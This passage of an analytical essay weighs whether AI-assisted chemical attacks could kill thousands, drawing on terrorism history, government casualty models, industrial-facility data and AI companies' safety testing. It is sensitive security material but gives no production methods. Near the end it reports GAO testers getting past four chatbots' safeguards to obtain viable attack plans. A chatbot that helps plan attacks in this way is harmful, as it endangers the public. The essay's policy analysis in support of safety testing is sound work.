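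He also does not think the "mass destruction" label is why people treat chemical weapons as special. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 per cent of respondents favoured American military intervention in Syria, but 63 per cent would have favoured it if the government used chemical weapons on civilians. The question named chemical weapons, so respondents were not simply reacting to the label.

This defence does not depend on chemical weapons being especially deadly, and Kallenborn agrees that the scales of harm differ. He and the critics disagree mainly about what the category is for, so their dispute is less informative about the casualty ceiling than its strong language suggests.

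Most of the critics were asking whether chemical weapons belong in the same category as nuclear weapons. An attack that killed two thousand people would fall short of that standard and still be one of the worst terrorist attacks in history. The claim that chemical weapons are no worse than conventional ones also does little to establish a low ceiling, because an air force can kill a great many people with conventional weapons. Enemark notes that a single night of firebombing killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo in March 1945. The comparison supports a low ceiling only for attackers who have nothing like an air force. That describes most of the people AI companies worry about, but the limit then comes from the attacker's resources as much as from the weapon.

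### Bergen's history of inflated forecasts

Officials have overestimated unconventional terrorism before. In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The forecast is hard to score because a crude chlorine bomb would count as such a weapon under only some of Carus's forty definitions.

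Peter Bergen, a journalist and terrorism scholar at the think tank New America, reviewed the record in a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration became so preoccupied with weapons of mass destruction that Vice President Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. Osama bin Laden encouraged such fears by claiming that al-Qaeda already had chemical and nuclear weapons.

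Terrorists have had little success with chemical weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but a CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blasts, not the gas, killed the victims. Would-be ricin poisoners in Britain, Germany and India never carried out their attacks. Bergen concludes that terrorists could build "weapons of mass disruption", which spread panic, but not true weapons of mass destruction.

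Bergen thinks AI may break this pattern, but nearly all of his reasons concern pathogens. In August 2026, Stanford University scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses. The viruses were not pathogens, but Bergen thinks they showed that AI had opened another path to biological agents. For chemical weapons, he mentions drug-discovery software that researchers had used to search for poisons, then adds a warning from the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin. She wrote that a list of toxic compounds does not show that anyone could make them or that they would be stable and effective.

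Bergen also cites evidence that terrorists have begun to use AI in their operations. A Cambridge researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of this involved chemical or biological weapons, which fits Bergen's observation that terrorists usually prefer methods they know to work, such as shootings and vehicle attacks.

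The article supports the low-ceiling argument because the chemical plots mostly failed, and even a longtime sceptic of WMD forecasts now fears pathogens far more than poisons. But part of his reasoning would also apply to chemicals. He attributes the past failures to high barriers to entry, which he expects AI to lower. If a lack of expertise held back the chemical plotters, their record becomes a less reliable guide once expert advice is easy to get. The amount of material would still limit casualties, however, because chemicals don't multiply as pathogens do.

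Bergen is less convincing when he says he takes the new warnings more seriously than the old ones because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. Those leaders know their own models well, but they are not specialists in terrorism, and they have commercial and political interests.

### Biological agents that do not spread

The argument from contagion does not distinguish chemical weapons from many biological agents, which are not contagious either. Enemark cites anthrax, whose reach is limited for that reason, and Q fever, which incapacitates people but rarely kills them. Toxins such as ricin also do not spread between people.

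If self-propagation is what makes a weapon potentially catastrophic, the important distinction is between contagious pathogens and everything else. Anthrax and ricin are not contagious, so they belong with sarin and chlorine, and a policy would be wrong to rank all biological weapons above all chemical weapons because diseases spread. Magic's threshold for help to non-experts, which mentions a "viable pandemic agent", fits this reasoning better than a threshold for biological weapons in general.

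The history of biological attacks is similar to that of chemical ones. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. In 1984, a cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon, and 751 people fell ill but nobody died. An accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in 1979 killed about 70. Enemark concludes that the harm from biological weapons varies enormously and that mass casualties are the least likely outcome.

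People who believe chemical attacks have a low casualty ceiling can accept all of this. Their claim is about chemical weapons, which pose a limited-casualty risk however one classifies anthrax. At most, they have to admit that some biological weapons pose a limited-casualty risk too.

They can also reply that even a pathogen that isn't contagious has an advantage over a chemical, because it multiplies inside each victim. Anthrax bacteria, for example, do not spread from person to person, but a small amount can do harm that would take far more of a chemical. The size of the release still limits how many people are infected, but that limit can be much higher than for the same amount of a chemical. The reply does not work for toxins, which cannot multiply.

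A 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, estimated the deaths from military attacks on an unprotected city the size of Washington. In the deadlier of its two scenarios, a nerve agent killed between 300 and 8,000 people, while a smaller amount of anthrax killed between 130,000 and three million.

Enemark harshly criticizes these figures, which the agency itself based on "somewhat arbitrary assumptions", and later authors who cite them without that warning. The figures are too uncertain to use as forecasts. But if they are even roughly right, the gap between the two agents is wide, and contagion does not explain it. That makes the case for worrying more about biological weapons stronger than it would be if it rested on contagion alone, although the same study also includes a scenario in which a chemical attack kills thousands.

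### Several releases at once, and the resources of a state

The casualty ceiling applies to a whole attack, which can include several releases. If each release could hurt at most 200 people, ten simultaneous releases of the same chemical could hurt up to 2,000.

Mueller's comparison with conventional weapons suggests a reply, which is that the harm from bombs and bullets also grows in proportion to the number used, and the attacker has to work for every increase. Each further release takes more material and probably more people, any of whom might make a mistake or talk to the police. As an illustration, if each release added an independent 10 per cent chance that the authorities discover the plot in time, a plot with one release would go undetected 90 per cent of the time, and a plot with ten releases only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The infection in the earlier example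 also went from one person to about 2,000, but it needed no further work from the attacker.

This is a good reason to expect large chemical attacks to be rare, but they would still be possible. On these invented numbers, about a third of the ten-release plots would go ahead. How fast the risk of discovery really grows depends on policing and on the groups involved, and cannot be worked out from the contrast with contagious disease.

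The limit is much higher still for a state, which can make chemicals on an industrial scale, does not have to hide from its own police, and has an army to deliver them. The 1993 estimate of up to 8,000 deaths assumed military means of this kind. Enemark accepts that Iraq's 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which used both chemical and conventional munitions, may have killed as many as 5,000 people, though Mueller disputes that figure.

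Defenders of the low ceiling can reply that governments able to do this can already kill as many people with ordinary bombs. Panofsky called chemical weapons "a relatively ineffective tool in warfare", partly because masks and protective clothing protect soldiers quite well, but he considered them a clear danger to civilians in terrorist attacks. A government with its own weapons scientists also needs a chatbot's help less than a small group does, so most AI companies aim their policies on known weapons at people with far fewer resources.

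The Islamic State fell between these two extremes. At its height, it had about 30,000 fighters and controlled a population larger than New York City's, which it could tax. It used chlorine devices dozens of times and made mustard agent between 2015 and 2017, but the mustard was of poor quality. Bergen judges that the group never built an effective program. This record is fairly good evidence that money, territory and recruits are not enough by themselves, but weaker evidence about what such a group could do if it also had reliable technical advice.

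## The case that chemical attacks can kill thousands or more

The argument that chemical attacks can cause only limited casualties depends on attackers being unable to get enough of a chemical or to use it well. Neither limit applies to governments, and people who think a chemical attack could kill thousands doubt that either holds for other attackers. Industry already makes toxic chemicals in bulk, so attackers may not need to make their own. Past attackers often failed through incompetence, which better advice might correct.

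The point about bulk chemicals predates the worry about AI. *Chemical Facility Security*, a 2006 Congressional Research Service report for members of the US Congress, accepted the general view that chemical agents are the least lethal "weapons of mass destruction", partly because it is difficult to produce a large quantity and get it to the target. But the report added that American companies store large quantities of industrial chemicals and pesticides at thousands of sites, often near where people live. An attacker who used these chemicals would not need to produce them.

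Stephenson (2005), in *Federal and Industry Efforts Are Addressing Security Issues at Chemical Facilities*, reported that about 15,000 American facilities had large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals. He was testifying to a Senate committee for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. About 4,000 of these facilities manufactured the chemicals, and the rest used or stored them.

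In a 1999 study, the GAO considered how hard it would be for terrorists to cause more than a thousand casualties with a chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the difficulty depended on the agent. The experts it consulted thought that industrial chemicals required little sophistication, but most biological agents and some chemical ones required a lot.

The easiest chemicals to get have also been less deadly, which weakens this argument. Industrial chemicals accounted for at least 90 of the roughly 200 terrorist uses of chemical agents between 1990 and 2020, according to a National Academies committee. But the committee also cites research that found attacks with them to be significantly less lethal than attacks with nerve agents. It still considers the potential for harm substantial because these chemicals are common and industry holds large amounts of them.

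### Whether better advice would make attacks deadlier

The Tokyo subway attack is the main example of poor execution. Aum Shinrikyo had the money and skill to make a nerve agent, but the National Academies' committee calls the cult's use of it crude and thinks a more sophisticated attack could have caused significantly more casualties. If so, the Tokyo death toll is a poor guide to what a more competent group could do with the same resources.

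Some statistical evidence also suggests that expertise matters. The committee reports findings from a database of people who pursued chemical or biological weapons without state backing. Those with more education were more likely to succeed in using an agent, and attacks by those with a college education injured far more people. However, the education of most people in the database is unknown, and the findings combine chemical and biological cases. Educated attackers also differ from others in ways that a chatbot can't supply. For example, the successful ones tended to be older and to have worked with the agents for longer.

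A similar earlier prediction gives some reason for doubt. In 2006 the Congressional Research Service reported that security experts no longer thought a lack of personal expertise limited the use of chemical weapons, because extremists could find partners with complementary skills, more people had scientific training, and the internet made it easier to learn and cooperate. Yet no terrorist chemical attack in the following years came close to killing a thousand people. Perhaps the internet helped people learn less than the experts assumed, in which case AI might provide the expertise that the internet did not, or perhaps expertise was never the main obstacle.

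In their brief for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein warn that AI "could reverse the progress made in the last fifty years to abolish chemical weapons". They say that language models and more specialised tools have together substantially reduced the expert knowledge needed, and that language models could help with many parts of a plot besides the chemistry. They therefore want developers to be required to test general-purpose models explicitly for their ability to help with chemical weapons.

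The brief supports the claim that more people could attempt a chemical attack better than it supports the claim that one attack could kill thousands. In setting out the problem, Chaudhry and Klein don't estimate how many people an AI-assisted chemical attack would kill, and the language-model experiment they describe in most detail was about pathogens. They also call the small attacks of the past fifty years "isolated cases", which is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' count of about 200 uses by terrorists alone in three decades. An August 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* likewise argued that AI makes chemical weapons more accessible.

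### What a record of small attacks leaves open

Most chemical attacks by terrorists hurt few people or nobody. According to the National Academies, about 80 per cent of perpetrators killed no one, and fewer than a dozen caused most of the deaths and injuries. When a few attacks cause most of the harm, the typical attack is a poor guide to how harmful the worst one could be.

The record of past attacks does not rule out a real risk of one that kills thousands. The roughly 200 uses between 1990 and 2020 killed at least 150 people in total and possibly more than 900, so presumably no single attack killed thousands. Suppose each attack had the same small chance *p* of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no such attack in 200 is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. If *p* were one in 500, this would be about 67 per cent, so there would probably have been no such attack in those three decades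 even though the danger was real.

The record of past attacks does limit how high *p* could be. If *p* were 1.5 per cent, the chance of seeing 200 attacks without one that killed thousands would be only about 5 per cent, so a much higher value is hard to believe. But terrorists used chemicals six or seven times a year on average, and at that rate a *p* of 1.5 per cent would mean an attack that killed thousands about once every ten years. There have been too few attacks to rule this out.

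But it is unrealistic to assume that all the attacks had the same chance of killing thousands. Most involved less toxic chemicals and crude methods, and many could not have killed that many people. The relevant attacks are those by groups that had a serious chance of causing mass death, and there have been very few of them, so the record is even less informative about capable attackers. This lack of cases doesn't show that capable attackers would succeed, and anyone who claims that chemical attacks can kill thousands or more still needs positive evidence.

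The National Academies' committee concluded in 2024 that the threat consists of many attacks with lower consequences, "punctuated by the possibility of occasional large-scale, potentially mass-casualty events". The committee calls large attacks only a possibility, and "mass-casualty" covers injuries as well as deaths, so a reader could accept the finding and still doubt that a terrorist attack would kill thousands. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons* similarly describes terrorist use of chemicals against civilians as "a low probability, high consequence event".

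### Modelled death tolls

No terrorist chemical attack has killed thousands, so the evidence that one could comes largely from models. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) contains the comparison that Enemark criticized, which estimated that a nerve agent attack on an unprotected city would kill between 300 and 8,000 people. That range covers the same attack under three sets of conditions. The highest estimates for two of them are 700 and 800 deaths, while the estimates for the third range from 3,000 to 8,000. In the study's less deadly scenario, the nerve agent would kill between 60 and 200 people.

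In the same study, the agency estimated that nuclear weapons would kill between 23,000 and 1.9 million people, depending mainly on the size of the bomb. It warned that the results of chemical and biological attacks are much harder to predict than those of nuclear attacks. It also expected chemical weapons to be less lethal than ordinary explosives against well-protected people. So the study supports the claim that a military chemical attack can kill thousands, but only when conditions suit the attacker and the victims are unprotected.

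The US National Planning Scenarios include higher casualty estimates. The Homeland Security Council, which advised the president, issued these 15 hypothetical disasters in July 2004 for federal, state and local authorities to prepare for. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) reproduces a summary of them from a 2005 report to Congress. Four of the scenarios are chemical attacks, and the table compares them with some of the others.

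| Scenario | Deaths | Other people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack: blister agent | 150 | 70,000 in hospital |
| Chemical attack: toxic industrial chemicals | 350 | 1,000 in hospital |
| Chemical attack: nerve agent | 6,000 | 350 injured |
| Chemical attack: chlorine | 17,500 | 100,000 in hospital |
| Biological attack: plague | 2,500 | 7,000 injured |
| Biological attack: anthrax | 13,000, including injuries | Included in the deaths column |
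| Attack with improvised bombs | 100 | 450 in hospital |
| Natural influenza pandemic | 87,000 | 300,000 in hospital |

The chlorine scenario kills seven times as many people as the plague attack, and more than the anthrax attack kills and injures together. Its death toll is the highest the summary gives for any terrorist attack, though for a nuclear explosion the summary gives only the number of people evacuated. These scenarios, written by American planners, count against the view that biological attacks are always deadlier than chemical ones.

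The planners probably wanted a range of emergencies that hospitals, police and local governments could prepare for, not a comparison of the worst attack of each kind. The Office of Technology Assessment's lowest figure for anthrax in its deadlier scenario, 130,000 deaths, is ten times the planners' total for deaths and injuries. We therefore can't use the scenarios to judge whether chemical or biological weapons could kill more people, but they do show that officials considered a chemical attack with thousands of deaths realistic enough to plan for.

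The estimates also depend heavily on the planners' assumptions. The deadliest chemical scenario kills more than a hundred times as many people as the mildest. In the nerve agent scenario, deaths outnumber injuries by about 17 to one, whereas in Tokyo far more people were injured than killed. For deaths to outnumber injuries that heavily, an attack would have to go almost perfectly for the attacker. The blister agent scenario, with 150 deaths and 70,000 people in hospital, is much closer to what usually happens with such agents, though on a huge scale.

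The Department of Homeland Security later produced lower estimates. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department used more sophisticated models and concluded that a release at the country's highest-risk facility would cause "under 10,000 potential fatalities". It expected fewer than 40,000 people to show any effects, from near-fatal poisoning to a minor skin blemish. CBS News attributes similar figures for a worst-case release to Robert Stephan, then an acting undersecretary at the department.

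This estimate is well below the 17,500 deaths in the chlorine scenario. It is an upper estimate for one exceptional site, so most facilities must pose much less danger. But it is still consistent with an attack that kills several thousand people, and it comes from a department that had just revised its numbers down.

### The 123 facilities said to be able to kill a million people

A National Academies committee, citing a 2006 publication, reports that 123 facilities in the United States had enough toxic industrial chemicals to kill a million or more people. If that meant an attack on any of them could kill a million, chemical weapons would belong in the same category as pandemics and nuclear bombs, and there would be no dispute about whether an attack could kill thousands.

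The number appears to come from data that do not measure deaths. Under the Clean Air Act, companies that hold more than a certain amount of a listed chemical must send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For the plan, they estimate how far the chemical could travel in a worst-case accident before it became relatively harmless, then count the people who live within that distance of the facility. EPA's *Methods to identify affected populations* describes this count as the residential population of the area that the hypothetical release could affect.

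In the EPA's 2003 data, 123 facilities had more than a million people inside the circle. Stephenson told the Senate that these people "could be at risk of exposure to a cloud of toxic gas", not that they would die. The 2006 Congressional Research Service report also gives the figure of 123 and explains that "affected" means potentially exposed.

The EPA thought a release was unlikely to reach everyone in the circle, because wind would usually carry the gas in one direction, over only part of the area. The calculation also leaves out many of the safety measures that facilities use to limit a release, and it does not distinguish people who would suffer mild irritation from people who would die.

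Suppose a million people live evenly spread inside the circle. If the gas covered a tenth of the area, it would reach 100,000 of them. If one in fifty of those died, the death toll would be 2,000. These fractions are invented, but they show that having a million people in the circle is consistent with a death toll in the low thousands or a much smaller one.

In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security tried to make a more realistic count, using the EPA's data but including only people in a wedge-shaped area downwind of each facility. It found just two facilities that threatened at least a million people, according to the Congressional Research Service. The later models lowered the estimated danger much further, to fewer than 10,000 deaths at the most dangerous site. That is less than a hundredth of the million deaths that the National Academies' wording suggests for each of 123 facilities.

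The EPA's method can understate the danger in one respect. It was designed for accidents, so it covers a release from a single vessel or pipe rather than from the whole site. Stephenson warned that a deliberate attack could have worse consequences than the official worst case. But in its 2004 exercise, the department assumed that all the chemicals at a facility escaped at once and still found only two facilities that threatened a million people.

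One could defend the committee's sentence as a claim about how much of a chemical a facility stores. A facility might hold a million lethal doses even if no conceivable release would deliver them to a million people. The EPA's circles don't measure this either, since they are used to count residents, not doses. In any case, the number of doses in a tank is a very poor guide to how many people would die.

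Another well-known figure has changed meaning in a similar way. In 2002 the *Washington Post* reported that a classified Army study put the possible deaths and injuries from a terrorist chemical attack in a crowded area at up to 2.4 million. Army officials later told the GAO that this was the number of people who might seek medical treatment, including those with minor irritations or concerns. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, notes that the Army rescinded the study.

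More recent counts of the facilities are lower. A congressional report covered by CBS News found between 106 and 111 with a million or more people nearby. *RMP Facilities in the United States as of December 2019* (Gottron and Shea 2020), a memorandum for a House committee, reports 83. It also reports 362 facilities with between 100,000 and a million people in the circle, compared with about 600 in the 2003 data.

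The fall from 123 to 83 does not mean that the danger fell by a third, because a facility leaves the program if it reduces its stock below the legal threshold and can join the million-person group if more people move nearby. Gottron and Shea describe their numbers as a snapshot and say that any one release is unlikely to physically affect everyone in a circle. An accurate version of the famous claim is that in 2003 more than a million people lived within reach of a hypothetical worst-case release at each of 123 American facilities.

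The correction removes the figure of a million deaths but doesn't affect the case that chemical attacks can kill thousands. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which reportedly killed about 3,800 people, shows that an industrial chemical can kill on that scale.

### Why the models exceed experience

A model of a worst-case attack usually starts with a successful release, so it leaves out attackers who gave up, were caught, poisoned themselves or made something that didn't work. The historical record includes those failures. If one plot in a thousand led to an attack that killed 5,000 people and the rest killed nobody, the model's figure of 5,000 and a long record of harmless plots would both be accurate. The average would be five deaths per plot, so it would be wrong to treat 5,000 as the expected result.

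Many models also assume that people do little to protect themselves. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated deaths among people without protection, and Gottron and Shea point out that the EPA's worst cases leave out the emergency measures that operators and others might take. In a real release, some people leave, others stay indoors with the windows closed, and hospitals treat many of the injured. These measures help less when a release is sudden and nobody recognises it for some time.

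Accidental chemical releases in the United States rarely resemble the ones in facilities' official worst-case plans. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied the accident histories that about 14,500 facilities had submitted to the EPA. The facilities reported 1,913 accidents in the five years to June 1999, with 33 workers killed and no deaths off site. More than 200,000 local residents had to leave the area or take shelter. Most of these accidents were far from a worst case, so they can't show how many people a deliberate attack would kill.

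Predictions of gas attacks on cities have been wrong before. After the gas attacks of the First World War, many European politicians, officers and writers expected aircraft to drop poison gas on cities in the next war, and the British government gave gas masks to tens of millions of civilians. In the Second World War, air forces bombed Europe's cities with terrible results, but they used explosives and incendiaries, not poison gas.

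Many forecasters probably exaggerated how deadly gas would be, but the war didn't test that part of the forecast because the predicted gas attacks never happened. They were clearly wrong to assume that governments would use a weapon because they had it. Fear of retaliation may have held governments back, and the masks may have made an attack look less worthwhile. A small group today might not have the same reasons for restraint, so we can learn more from the failed forecasts about the danger of ignoring attackers' choices than about the maximum number of casualties.

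### Whether a chemical attack could become a global catastrophe

The official models reasonably support the claim that one chemical attack could kill thousands, but none of them estimates a death toll close to that of a global catastrophe. Killing a million people would take about 57 successful attacks as deadly as the chlorine scenario, and the first would put governments everywhere on alert.

Anyone arguing that chemical weapons could cause a global catastrophe would have to explain how an attack could keep growing after the release, or how someone could carry out a great many large attacks before the authorities stopped them. The estimates from the Office of Technology Assessment, the Homeland Security Council and the Department of Homeland Security don't show how either could happen, since each describes a limited number of deaths from a particular attack or release. A war between states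 with large chemical arsenals might come closer to a global catastrophe, but that danger is very different from a small group with an AI model.

Chaudhry and Klein's warning of harm on "a potentially global scale" appears in a passage about AI-assisted pathogens. They also warn about untreatable new poisons, which could make a local attack considerably worse without making it spread.

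## The case for treating chemical risk as smaller, likelier and separate

Some specialists accept that a chemical attack cannot grow the way a pandemic can, but they don't think this justifies how little attention AI companies seem to give chemical risk. They think chemical attacks are more likely than the worst biological attacks, though smaller, and are different enough to need their own tests and experts.

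If chemical attacks are more likely, companies have a reason to spend more on preventing them. Whatever they spend, they also have a reason to let chemists do the testing if chemical work differs technically from biological work. Someone could think chemical attacks are rare and still consider a virologist the wrong person to judge whether a model can help with one.

### Hersman and Nelson on the pandemic proxy

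Hersman and Nelson open their essay in *Time* with a 2023 briefing for White House officials, where Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes. The tubes contained ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe and ideas about targets. Hersman and Nelson are glad that companies now take pandemics seriously, but they think the field has become "overly focused" on one imagined attacker, the "lone wolf virus terrorist".

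They object to the focus on lone attackers as well as the focus on viruses. Concentrating on individuals, they write, leaves threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined. They do not apply this point to chemistry specifically, but it matters there because a larger chemical attack needs more material, which a group can usually get more easily than one person. A company that tests only whether its model could help a lone novice may overlook the users most able to carry out a large chemical attack.

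Hersman and Nelson argue that building and deploying a chemical weapon such as sarin involves "an entirely different set of technical steps" from those for a virus, so AI models need distinct safety tests for it. This doesn't quite follow. Biological tests could still be a good proxy if the models that did best in biology also did best in chemistry, as they might if both depended on general scientific ability. Hersman and Nelson give no test results showing whether scores in the two fields are correlated.

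A better argument supports their conclusion even if the scores move together perfectly. Suppose a company added safeguards once a model scored 80 on its biological test, but models became dangerous in chemistry at a biological score of 60. The company would release every model scoring between 60 and 80 without protection against chemical misuse. It could find out where the chemical danger began only by testing chemistry directly at least once.

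Because chemical and biological weapons involve different technical steps, a filter trained to recognise dangerous questions about pathogens may miss dangerous questions about poisons, even if the model is equally good at answering both.

Hersman and Nelson also complain that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks. A company might have tested for these attacks too and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid showing attackers what its model does well. Outsiders then can't tell whether a company tested and found little or never tested.

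Hersman and Nelson suspect that companies have retreated from some safety commitments partly because they lack the classified information needed to fulfil them. Governments know more about who is trying to get these weapons, while companies know more about their models and can see suspicious behaviour by users. The two therefore propose partnerships between people with security clearances in government and in companies. This would help with biological threats too, but it may matter more for chemical ones if the likely attackers are groups that intelligence agencies already watch.

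### Testing what a model enables

In the LessWrong post *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity*, a chemist who wanted to move into AI safety says people more often than not responded to this background with, "oh so you're doing biosecurity, right?" This is one person's experience, but it illustrates how a field could end up with few chemists without anyone deciding to exclude them. If biologists then write most of the joint tests, the questions are likely to be mainly about pathogens, and the graders may miss mistakes that a chemist would catch.

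A separate chemical test could still be a poor one. The obvious design is a set of questions about each of, say, 500 dangerous substances. Safety databases already contain much of this information, because people who handle toxic chemicals need to know the hazards. A model that answered every question correctly might make a laboratory safer but give an attacker very little help.

The list would also be incomplete, since the number of possible molecules is enormous. Recognising all 500 substances wouldn't show that a model could help anyone misuse them, and a low score wouldn't rule out its helping with a substance that wasn't listed. The danger also depends on the amount, the setting and the user's purpose, so a fact that is harmless in an undergraduate lecture may matter a great deal to someone trying to produce a chemical in bulk.

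The alternative is to test whether people with a model can plan difficult chemical work, or find out why it went wrong, when similar people without the model cannot. *An AI4Chemist's perspective on biosecurity* gives a similar standard for biology, which is whether an AI system meaningfully reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a dangerous task. This standard is close to the definition of uplift and applies to chemistry with little change.

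Such tests are harder to run than a quiz, partly because a realistic test of a dangerous task can be dangerous. Experienced chemists also rely on practical judgement that they would struggle to write down, and much of their evidence comes as images and instrument readings, so a text-only test can miss useful abilities. A model that scores badly by itself may also become much more helpful when someone combines it with search, databases or human expertise.

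None of this requires separate institutions for chemistry and biology. The two fields can share methods for recruiting participants and comparing groups with and without access to a model, and they have to cooperate on toxins, which fall under both. But they need different tasks and different experts to judge the answers.

Someone who worries mainly about pandemics will ask why a company should pay for separate chemical tests when nobody has identified a way to do comparable harm with chemicals. Supporters of these tests can concede the difference in scale, and some do. They claim only that some dangerous abilities are specific to chemistry and that a mainly biological test could miss them.

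However, if a company can afford ten specialists, each chemist it hires means one fewer biologist. The technical differences between the fields are not enough to show that this trade is worthwhile, because that also depends on how likely chemical attacks are.

### Whether "likelier" means likelier with AI

Hersman and Nelson want more attention to "more probable AI-enabled threats, not just the most apocalyptic ones". This could mean that chemical attacks are more common than biological ones, or that AI will cause more of them. The record of about 200 terrorist uses of chemicals in three decades supports the first claim, but most of it predates chatbots, so it isn't evidence of what AI adds. Hersman and Nelson don't estimate AI's effect, and their one detailed example of a chatbot's help, Casagrande's, was biological.

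Suppose that without AI there would be seven chemical attacks a year and one biological attack every ten years. If AI doubled the number of biological attacks and had no effect on chemical ones, chemical attacks would still be 35 times as common, but every additional attack would be biological. If AI also increased chemical attacks by just 10 per cent, it would add seven chemical attacks and one biological attack every ten years.

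So the frequency of past attacks matters only if AI helps chemical attackers at least a little. There is some reason to expect that it would, because some people have wanted to use chemicals and have been able to get them, and such people would use better advice. But people have also carried out crude attacks without AI, and attackers like them may gain nothing from a chatbot.

Hersman and Nelson address governments and companies together, but their argument from likelihood is stronger for governments. A hospital preparing for emergencies should care about the total number of chemical attacks, whatever their cause, while an AI company deciding which answers to block has more reason to care about the attacks its model would make possible.

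The claim that chemical attacks are more likely should also specify the size of the attack. Someone may want to use a chemical to kill one particular person, and AI advice might help with that too. Such a murder is far more likely than a pandemic, but it would not meet the casualty threshold in any of the laws or policies that define catastrophic harm. The evidence that chemical attacks are more likely gets weaker as the size of the attack increases. No terrorist has yet killed thousands of people with chemicals, so frequent small attacks do not show that a chemical attack on that scale is more likely than a biological one.

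### Chemical plots as rehearsals

Most of Hersman and Nelson's arguments will not persuade a reader who cares only about pandemics, but one is aimed at such readers. They write that a person who looks into how AI could help with poisons or bombs "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". A company that ignored smaller threats might then miss the early signs of the biological attack it feared most.

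They support this with no case or data, and by writing "may" they commit themselves to very little. Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known group to pursue both kinds of weapon, does not fit the pattern well, though a single group can't show what others would do. It attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s, before it had made any sarin, and became notorious for chemical attacks after its biological ones had failed.

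The rehearsal argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the technical steps are entirely different. If they are, practice with a chemical weapon teaches a would-be biological attacker little about the laboratory work. Hersman and Nelson, who warn that AI could help people get round export controls and hide their tracks, could reply that a chemical plot might teach someone how to do both, or how much a chatbot will reveal before anyone notices. This is more plausible, but it also applies to other secret projects, such as smuggling, where people learn to hide purchases.

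Chemical plots could be a useful warning of biological ones even if few chemical plotters ever turn to biology. Suppose 1,000 people ask chatbots for help with a chemical attack and ten people plan a biological one, including four of the 1,000 who began with chemicals. Only 0.4 per cent of those asking about chemicals would go on to biology, so one such request would be very weak evidence of a biological plot. But a company that watched for chemical plots would have an early chance to catch four of the ten biological plotters. The value of the warning depends on the share of biological attackers who start with chemicals, and Hersman and Nelson give no figure for it.

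A company that discovers someone planning a chemical attack already has a strong reason to act. The possibility that the person will later try something worse would matter mainly to a company that had decided chemical attacks were too small to look for.

### Whether bombs and guns should come first

If likelihood is a good reason to pay more attention to chemical weapons, it seems a better reason to pay attention to conventional ones. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws this conclusion in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026). He thinks AI companies are right to work on CBRN threats but have done much less about guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people a year. He wants companies to give conventional threats "a similar level of importance", hire experts on them, and consider each threat's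 probability as well as its size.

Brobst has better evidence than Hersman and Nelson that attackers are already using AI for the threats he describes, though none of his examples of actual AI use involves a chemical weapon. Police described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Members of the Islamic State have asked AI for help with homemade bombs, and a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026.

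The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has found a similar trend. In ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), Thomas Renard and colleagues report at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. They also cite tests by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, in which a third of 27 AI models gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorists.

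GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) also describes covert US government tests of widely used chatbots on attack planning. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators tested two systems on an attack with an explosive device and two on an attack on the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours each and judged the resulting plans largely viable, although they had also used outside sources and their own experience.

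These findings do not establish how much AI adds, because a plotter who consults a chatbot might have found the same advice elsewhere. Brobst therefore faces the same difficulty as Hersman and Nelson. Anthropic questioned whether the GAO had shown any advantage over an ordinary internet search, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

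Brobst argues that better information makes conventional attacks deadlier, citing two American bombings. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, while he puts the deaths from the Boston Marathon attack of 2013 at five. He attributes much of the difference to the Oklahoma City bombers' better access to information. But the Boston bombers had the internet of 2013, while the Oklahoma City bombers learned from military training, manuals and a novel. The comparison suggests that training and preparation matter more than access to information, and it is unclear how much of either a chatbot can supply.

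Even so, conventional terrorism kills so many more people overall that a small effect from AI would matter. If it killed 5,000 people a year and AI increased that by 10 per cent, another 500 people would die each year. Chemical terrorism killed about 30 people a year between 1990 and 2020, even on the higher of the National Academies' figures, so it would have to become nearly eighteen times as deadly to add as many deaths.

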